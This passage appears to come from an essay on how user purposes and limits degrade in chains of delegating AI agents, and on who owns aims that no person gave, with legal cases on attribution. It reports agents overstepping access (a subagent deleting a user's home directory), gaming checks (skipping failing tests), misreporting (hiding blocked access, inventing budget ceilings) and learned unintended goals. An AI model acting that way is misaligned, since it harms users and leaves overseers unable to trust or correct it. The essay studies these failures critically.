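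Suppose the listings agent receives a message that says "the clinic", and the town has four equally likely clinics. However well the agent reasons, it has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. If it may ask one question of the form "Is it this one?", its chance rises to one in two, because after a "no" it can still guess among the remaining three. Ao and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for a planning problem in which two providers must share a time slot. With *h* possibilities left and *q* checks allowed, no method succeeds with probability above (*q* + 1)/*h*.

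The choice of what to leave out of a report matters as much as the report's length. In one of Ao and colleagues' examples, a service centre can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. A specialist can report whether one named provider is free, or whether any provider is free. Both reports are accurate and take a single yes or no. If the named provider is free, the coordinator can complete the plan at once, but a yes to the broader question only tells the coordinator which record is worth reading. The best report therefore depends on what the coordinator will have to decide and on whether it can ask again. Ao and colleagues assume that reports are accurate and that the records don't change during planning, but the records do change when the surgeon moves an operation across the river.

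Zeng cites Ao and colleagues, who reported that accuracy fell from 90.7 per cent to 22.5 per cent over five stages of delegation, a much steeper fall than any in the relay experiment. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, since each stage of such a pipeline transforms the content, whereas the links in the relay experiment only had to write it out again. If so, the near-perfect scores apply to chains that only pass a message along.

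### Links that have work to do

Agents in use transform what they receive, and one link can be enough to spoil a task. *Lost in Delegation* compares a single agent that searches the web with an orchestrator that must pass each question to a subagent. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models on simple factual questions about book publication dates, Nobel laureates' ages, economic growth rates and product launch dates.

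A single agent and an orchestrator with subagents both got 77 per cent right on facts from before the models' training ended. On later facts, the single agent scored 75 per cent and the orchestrator with subagents 66 per cent. Having to delegate lowered GPT-5's score the most, from 89 per cent to 35 per cent on recent growth figures.

The orchestrators often added something to the question, and on recent facts the addition was frequently false. When a user asked for the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a new book, an orchestrator treated it as a film and told its subagent to find the most notable film or short film with that title. However well the subagent searched, it could not answer the user's question. The title reached the subagent intact, but the orchestrator had filled a gap in its own knowledge with a guess and added that guess to the instruction. Similarly, Anthropic's early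 subagents each interpreted "research the semiconductor shortage" in their own way.

Information was also lost on the way back. One subagent could not open the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors, but did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed in the same way. Another subagent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and treated the answer as wrong. The researchers tried telling subagents to report such failures and forbidding repeated questions, but neither helped much.

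Errors also accumulate in the documents that models edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 fields, from programming to crystallography and musical notation, with 19 models. Even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content after 20 interactions. The paper describes the errors as sparse and severe, so most interactions probably did little harm and a few did a great deal, rather than each corrupting about 1.4 per cent. A person who finds no errors in an early draft therefore has little evidence that the twentieth will be sound.

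The limits in an instruction, meaning what the user has forbidden or kept for herself, seem more fragile than its goal. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, describes a pattern in which the goal survives every hand-over while the limit weakens, then disappears, and an agent finally breaks it. The paper recalls an incident in which a subagent issued a command that deleted most of a user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent that could reach the whole file system, access that the user's request had never authorised. Zeng's briefs also contained prohibitions, and a strong model passed them on when its task was to pass on everything. An orchestrator that writes a new instruction, however, has to decide what the subagent needs, and it can easily leave out a limit because the work can proceed without it.

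Evidence from ordinary use is more plentiful but harder to interpret. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. In 13.0 per cent of these cases the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5 per cent it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and in 7.5 per cent it did work outside the task. Only 0.6 per cent, or 42 cases, involved agents that started unnecessary subagents or gave them too much power.

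Delegation between agents may go wrong more often than that last figure suggests, because users seldom see the messages that agents send one another and would usually report a bad hand-over as a bad result. Mittal and colleagues also warn against using the posts to estimate how common each failure is. In their survey of 73 experienced users, the number who had met a type of failure did not correlate with how often it appeared on Reddit. The respondents rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice.

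### How to test whether the purpose survived

Most of these studies measure wording, facts or tone. Similarity scores are the crudest of these measures, since a message that changes "under £150" to "over £150" would probably still count as very similar to the original. Even the search experiments, which score the final answer, use questions that fully state what the asker wants, such as when a book came out.

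*MasDrift* comes closer, because the limits a user sets often protect her purpose in giving the task. Some of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected also come closer. One user had asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. This arguably satisfied the wording of the request but brought the user no nearer to a working program.

An experiment to test whether a user's purpose survives the chain would need pairs of requests with the same words but different purposes. Suppose one user tells the assistant early in their conversation that the clinic may call her during the night. Another says that her brother is keeping watch and that she badly needs one undisturbed night. Both then type the same request for a quiet hotel under £150 near the clinic. The researchers supply a list on which exactly two hotels meet the typed conditions.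 One has a night porter and guests coming and going at all hours, while the other locks its door at 10 p.m. and is silent until morning.

Every chain that respects the conditions will choose one of these two hotels, so a score for facts would be perfect either way. But a chain that has lost the users' remarks has to treat both requests alike. If it picks the hotel with the porter with probability *p* for either user, it chooses correctly for both with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter. Chains that choose correctly for both users in clearly more than a quarter of pairs must have passed on something of what each wanted the room for. A second set of pairs would keep the purpose and change the wording, and the choice should then stay the same.

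The researchers would then vary the number of links and what each link receives: the previous message alone, that message with the original request attached, or the whole conversation. They would also need a single agent that has the whole conversation and makes the choice itself. If that agent fails as often as the chain does, the failures come from misunderstanding the purpose, not from the hand-overs.

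The score should depend on the hotel chosen, not on the messages. One assistant might write "must have a night porter" without mentioning the father, and the purpose would still get through as a condition. Another might pass on the whole story to a listings agent that ignores it. If a chain fails, reading its messages afterwards would show where it went wrong.

In a harder version, after the assistant has sent its instruction, a notice would appear on the clinic's website that the father's ward has moved across the river. The score would be the number of chains that stop and report the move.

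The users would have to write down their purposes and rank the hotels before they saw any result, since people may accept an outcome they never intended. Purposes that researchers invent are also tidier than real ones. A woman whose father is in hospital may want to stay near him and to sleep undisturbed, and may not have decided which matters more. Recruiting people who are planning real journeys would avoid this problem, but the researchers could not then control which hotels were on the list.

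## Whose purpose is it when one appears that nobody gave?

A test with pairs of users could show that a chain served a purpose other than theirs, but not whose purpose it was. Suppose the search agent has come to require that hotels serve breakfast. When the nearby hotels that do are full, the agent looks farther out and passes over the quiet hotel beside the clinic, which has a free room but doesn't serve breakfast. The user didn't set this requirement, and it fails the rules for additions because breakfast isn't a means to anything she has settled. If nobody else set it or left the chain to set it, the requirement is an *unowned purpose*.

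The breakfast example is invented, but in August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published a report attributing to OpenAI's agents a motive nobody had assigned them. On a strict reading of derived intentionality, the agents could not have such a motive.

### Four claims that conflict

Each of these claims is plausible taken alone:

1. Every link in a chain of AI agents has only derived intentionality.
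2. Some real aims that guide a chain are new to it, because no instruction from a person contained them.
3. No person is the source of these new aims.
4. A derived aim always has a person as its source.

The conflict appears if we treat the breakfast requirement as one of the real, new aims. It is an aim of the search agent and is about something, a hotel that serves breakfast, so it has intentionality. Any intentionality the search agent has is derived, so this aim is derived. A derived aim has a person as its source, so the breakfast requirement does too. Yet no person is the source of the new aims, including this one.

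In this argument, a "real" aim is one that exists as more than a manner of speaking, and its "source" is a person whose own thinking gave it its content. The user is therefore not the source, because the user's request only set off the search.

Dennett's remarks on systems and their parts would allow the aim to belong to the whole chain and not to any link. This avoids the contradiction only for someone who thinks that the chain can have original intentionality although none of its links does. Anyone who thinks that people supply all the chain's intentionality faces the same contradiction about the chain as a whole.

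### Did the aim guide the choice?

Adding a phrase to a request does not by itself create an aim. The assistant might write "with breakfast" and the search agent might ignore it, or the agent might return a hotel that serves breakfast but choose it for some other reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can be used to tell these cases apart. It defines the intention *with which* an agent acts, not a settled plan for the future, so its "intention" is close to what "aim" means here.

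Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, though he knew the fire would do so.

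For a single outcome *o*, an action *a* that the agent chose and an alternative *a*′, the condition is

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′ | *o* guaranteed)

where EU is the value that the agent expects from an action. The alternative must also be worse than *a* without the guarantee. Otherwise the guarantee would make no difference, and any outcome at all would count as intended.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search agent gives the hotel beside the clinic 7 points and a more distant one 8, of which 3 are for breakfast. If the user were sure of breakfast wherever she stayed, the nearer hotel would rise to 10 and the agent would choose it, so the agent intended breakfast. If the 3 points were for a swimming pool instead, guaranteeing breakfast would leave the nearer hotel at 7 and the agent would still choose the distant one. Breakfast would then be a side effect, like Alice's car.

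Nobody can read such points directly off a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which one fixes the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana straight away, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple.

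The test can also reveal an aim that nobody chose. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. So getting the coin was not its reason for running, or at least not a sufficient one. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which no one had wanted for its own sake.

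Telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed is a risky way to test whether it intended that outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the remark may instead have made the model recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, if an engineer told the search agent that the user's breakfast was taken care of, the agent might infer that the user cared about breakfast. It would be safer to change the hotel list so that every hotel served breakfast, and see whether the agent still returned the one beside the clinic.

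Even a clean result does not show whose aim it is. GPT-4 got the banana goal from an instruction. In another demonstration, it urged a user who feared a heart attack to call for emergency help, and gave different advice once an ambulance was on its way. Ward and colleagues trace that intention to the model's training. Both aims pass the same test because the definition concerns the agent's reasons for a choice, not where those reasons came from. Engineers could look for the origin by changing one thing at a time. If the breakfast requirement survived every change to the user's request but disappeared when they replaced the model, that would show it came from the model, but not that it belonged to the model or to anyone else.

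The test also doesn't settle whether an aim is real. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. Any system that adapts when someone guarantees an outcome meets it, including a thermostat, which leaves the heating off if the room is warm anyway. They argue that the definition is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, and they are unsure how well language models can be modelled that way.

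### Are the new aims only as-if?

Searle can deny that the breakfast requirement is a real aim. On his view, there is only the English phrase "with breakfast", the computation that produced it and the search that followed. To say that the agent *wants* a hotel with breakfast is as-if talk, like saying that water wants to run downhill. The comparison holds even when an as-if aim has large effects, since nobody infers that a river had a goal because it flooded one village and spared the next.

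People also readily see goals in what they observe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of simple geometric figures and described it as a scene of pursuit, fear and conflict. An agent that explains its choice of hotel in fluent English encourages this far more strongly.

This answer also applies to the user's own conditions. The search agent treats "under £150" and "with breakfast" alike, discarding any hotel that fails either. If its behaviour doesn't show that it really wants breakfast, it doesn't show that it really wants to save her money either. The only difference is that she asked for the price limit. Searle can accept this, because he thinks a machine has purposes only through the people who use it. But then examining the agent alone could not reveal which of its aims were hers, and someone would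 have to compare its instructions with her request.

An as-if aim can still steer real actions. A search agent that finds no breakfast on one website may try three more, whereas a river that meets a dam does not look for another way to reach the same village. Gervais and Nay measured this kind of persistence in their law article *The Phantom Agent*. In 50 trials, they asked an AI agent to build a small server program while its working environment failed in various ways, with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. The agent often changed its methods but never its objective. When it gave up, it named the obstacle instead of doing something easier.

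A person had assigned that objective, so the trials do not show that an agent would pursue an aim of its own making as stubbornly. They do give an engineer reason not to treat a new aim like a smudge on a letter, which changes the message only once. An agent with an unwanted aim may find ways around the measures meant to correct it. To predict those ways, the engineer has to ask what the agent is after, even if Searle allows the question only as a useful fiction.

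### Do the aims belong to the people behind the model?

Those who treat models as carriers of human text can accept that the requirement is a real aim and look for the person it came from. Lederman and Mahowald looked for a human intention in the user, the reader, the model's makers and its raters. Here the aim did not come from the user, although she wrote the prompt, and a message that only machines read has no human reader. That leaves the makers and the raters, and one could add the people who wrote the training text.

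All of these people plausibly contributed. Many travellers have written that they liked a hotel for its breakfast. Raters may have preferred answers that mentioned breakfast. The developers deliberately trained the model to fill in what users leave out. This explains the requirement without supposing that any machine has a will. It also fits what *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls an "agentic tool", a system that pursues goals with some independence while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use.

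However, the travellers wanted breakfast for themselves. None wanted a stranger whose father was in hospital to miss the nearest room because it didn't include breakfast. Under Haugeland's definition, the agent's purpose has derivative intentionality only if its source has the same content, and no traveller's wish did. The raters weren't the source either if they judged single answers and never saw an agent reject a hotel.

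The difficulty is worse when an aim has many sources, because it may then have no owner. The source of an aim explains where it came from, but an owner can change it, withdraw it and answer for it. The user owns the price limit because she can change it to £170 by saying so. If remarks by a million people shaped the model's preference for breakfast, any one of them could delete his remark and the requirement would almost certainly remain, and none of them could say why it excluded this hotel.

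The developers are better candidates for owner, since they can retrain the model. They may also have left such choices to it, as the farmer left the terms about the foal to his sister. If so, the breakfast requirement belongs to them. But presumably they left the model free to add only what a user would want, and a developer who saw this search would call the result a fault. One could reply that whoever delegates a choice has to accept some choices they dislike. That is a good reason to hold the developers responsible for the requirement, but it does not show that they were its source in the sense the contradiction requires.

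The agent in CoinRun is an even harder case for this view. It learned by playing, not from anybody's writing, so there are no authors to trace. Its makers wanted it to collect the coin, but it acquired a different aim.

### Does a link have aims of its own?

A philosopher who ascribes attitudes to models can drop the claim that every link has only derived intentionality. By Lederman and Mahowald's reasoning about "Marion Starlight", the simplest explanation of the distant hotel may be that the search agent wants a hotel with breakfast. The purpose would then belong to the agent.

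The view does not require the agent to be conscious or to look forward to anything. An interpretationist asks only whether the attribution explains the agent's behaviour better than rival attributions do, and Dretske would add that a system can acquire functions of its own through learning. Ordinary speech fits the view too. If a human travel agent had turned down the room beside the clinic because it did not include breakfast, we would say that this was her idea, even if she had once read a guidebook that recommended rooms with breakfast.

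But the contradiction remains unless the agent's attitudes are original as well as real. Someone might hold that the agent does want breakfast, but that this want is about breakfast only because people wrote the text the model learned from. The want would then still be derived, and the question of which person it came from would remain.

The claim that the purpose belongs to the agent is also weak. The subagent has probably stopped running by the time the user complains, so the requirement no longer has an owner. A new copy of the same model might impose the requirement again the next day, with no record of the first time, and it is unclear whether the two copies share one aim or have one each. The agent may apologise if asked, but it cannot pay for the wasted night, whereas a human travel agent who had the same idea could be made to pay for it and to regret it.

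If the links have aims of their own, the user's assistant is also less like a faulty instrument and more like an employee with opinions. She would have to find out what its aims were before she could rely on it, and a model would have composed any account it gave of its reasons.

### Can a purpose exist that no mind represents?

Dennett can hold that every link has only derived intentionality, as he thinks every human being does, and still deny that a derived aim must come from a person. In one of his examples, a cuckoo chick that has just hatched in another bird's nest tries to roll the other eggs over the edge. This removes its rivals for its adoptive parents' attention, but the chick has no inkling of that. Dennett calls a reason of this kind *free-floating*. It explains the chick's behaviour, although no mind ever had to represent it. Natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this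 way.

Dennett makes the same point about an enzyme that corrects errors in the chemistry of a cell. The enzyme doesn't know what an error is, but the best explanation of why it exists is that it removes errors *as* errors, so one can't state its purpose without that idea. Some biologists are tempted to avoid the puzzle by giving up all talk of purpose. Dennett thinks they are right that there is no stable position between doing that and accepting purposes that nobody had in mind, since anyone willing to say that eyes are for seeing has already accepted one.

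Dennett was not writing about language models, but training resembles selection in that it strengthens whatever led to highly rated results, and nothing in the procedure has to represent why they were rated highly. If answers that mentioned breakfast won more approval, a model may tend to look for breakfast because doing so won approval, even if no developer, rater or model ever had that thought. The requirement is then a derived aim that did not come from a person, and the other three claims can all be true.

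Training resembles evolution only in part, because its designers have foresight. Developers choose what to reward, and they test the result. To the extent that they foresaw a tendency and left it in place, it is theirs and not free-floating. Dennett's answer therefore fits best where developers did not know what their rewards were teaching, as in the coin example.

Some additions lack even a free-floating reason. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and if "with breakfast" appeared in a message once by chance and training had never favoured it, the phrase has a cause but no purpose. A tendency that training did strengthen may also be a by-product. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes the selection *of* a feature from selection *for* it. If raters liked long answers, and long answers list more of a hotel's amenities, training would have selected for length, and the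 breakfast requirement would be a by-product with no purpose, like the sound of a heartbeat.

Dennett's answer also allows that sometimes there is no fact about what the purpose is. In the original levels of CoinRun, running to the end always meant getting the coin, so the training history alone does not determine which of the two the agent was learning to do. The agent's behaviour when the coin was moved favours one reading, but for other agents nobody may ever find a case that distinguishes the readings.

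Searle would call the chick's reason as-if too, and he and Dennett differ only over whether to call the breakfast requirement a purpose. Both can agree that no person meant it, that training produced it and that it guided the search. On either view, the user still doesn't know whom to hold responsible, since a free-floating reason belongs to no one and Searle thinks there was no purpose at all.

### How courts assign what an agent did

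Courts must decide cases before this dispute is settled, and Gervais and Nay argue that they can. They describe legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, never simply a report of what went on in someone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer claimed that he had agreed in writing to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended. Gervais and Nay conclude that Searle's distinction matters little here: "Law has never required that intent be 'original.'"

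Gervais and Nay separate an AI agent's *status*, meaning whether it is a legal person that can hold rights, from *attribution*, meaning which person or company has to answer for what it did. A court can settle attribution without settling status. Courts have long done this with animals, making the keeper of an animal with known dangerous tendencies pay for the harm it does without deciding what the animal intended. Gervais and Nay consider software an easier case than animals because people designed its objectives. The CoinRun agent is a reason to be cautious about that step, though its makers did design the training that produced its objective.

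American statutes on electronic contracts already allow software to make a contract that no person reviews, and they treat the decision to use the software as the intent. So if the assistant books a non-refundable room with breakfast, and the booking is within the authority the user gave it, she may owe the money even though she never wanted breakfast. Gervais and Nay add that the more discretion someone delegates, the more of the risk they should bear, as with a human agent.

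To show that the problem is practical, the article reports experiments in which two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, with general goals but no template. The agents agreed on terms that were in neither side's instructions, and claimed budget ceilings that nobody had set. The false ceilings served an assigned goal, so they are not purposes without an owner, but a principal might still disown them. The article doesn't give a figure for how often either happened, and an AI coding agent, Claude Code, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering. The experiments are better evidence that such additions occur than of how common they are.

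Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, those who deploy a system, those who build it into other products, and users, according to what each controlled. They oppose making the agent a legal person, because no one can meaningfully punish or deter it and the people in control could use its legal status to avoid responsibility.

Two rulings from 2026 fit this account, though they assign an AI system's conduct to different parties. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser has an AI assistant that can shop for the user, under an American statute against unauthorised access to computers. As JOLT Digest explains, the trial court sharply distinguished the user's consent from Amazon's authorisation and granted an injunction against Perplexity in March. The Ninth Circuit appeal court set the injunction aside on 4 August. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes the appeal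 court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The court found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, partly because the software sent what was on the screen through the user's own device. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the question was new to the courts.

In June a German court had held Google liable for its search engine's AI-generated summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The American court thus assigned the conduct to the user and the German court to the company. The courts faced different questions, one about entering a computer and the other about publishing false statements, but neither answer depended on whether the software had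 a mind.

The American ruling is narrow. ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that the court did not decide whether a developer could be liable for its agent under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, or whether a developer with closer control over an agent might count as the one who gains access. Perplexity's assistant was doing the kind of thing its users had asked for, so the case offers little guidance about an agent that pursues something its user never wanted.

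A person can also become responsible for an unauthorised act after it happens. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that under the American doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of such an act may be treated as having authorised it. If the user learns that the assistant booked a more expensive room because of the breakfast, then stays there and eats the breakfast, the hotel could argue that the booking is now hers. If that argument succeeded, she would be bound by a contract that resulted from an aim that was nobody's when the assistant made the search.

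Criminal law is harder, because many offences require a particular state of mind. Law firms told Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) that no court had yet considered how to determine intent when a program, rather than a person, causes an intrusion into a computer. Gervais and Nay would not attribute a guilty mind to the machine. They suggest asking whether the people responsible for releasing it consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That is recklessness, which doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the exact harm. Speakers at a Washington panel described in Keith's *Panel* (2026) similarly warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law.

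Legislators and companies are meanwhile trying to settle the matter in opposite ways. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill, announced by two American senators on 1 October 2026, that would expose those who build AI agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack into something. It also reports that one large provider's new commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The bill is not law, and a term of that kind governs only what the provider and its customer owe each other, since an outsider harmed by the agent never agreed to it.
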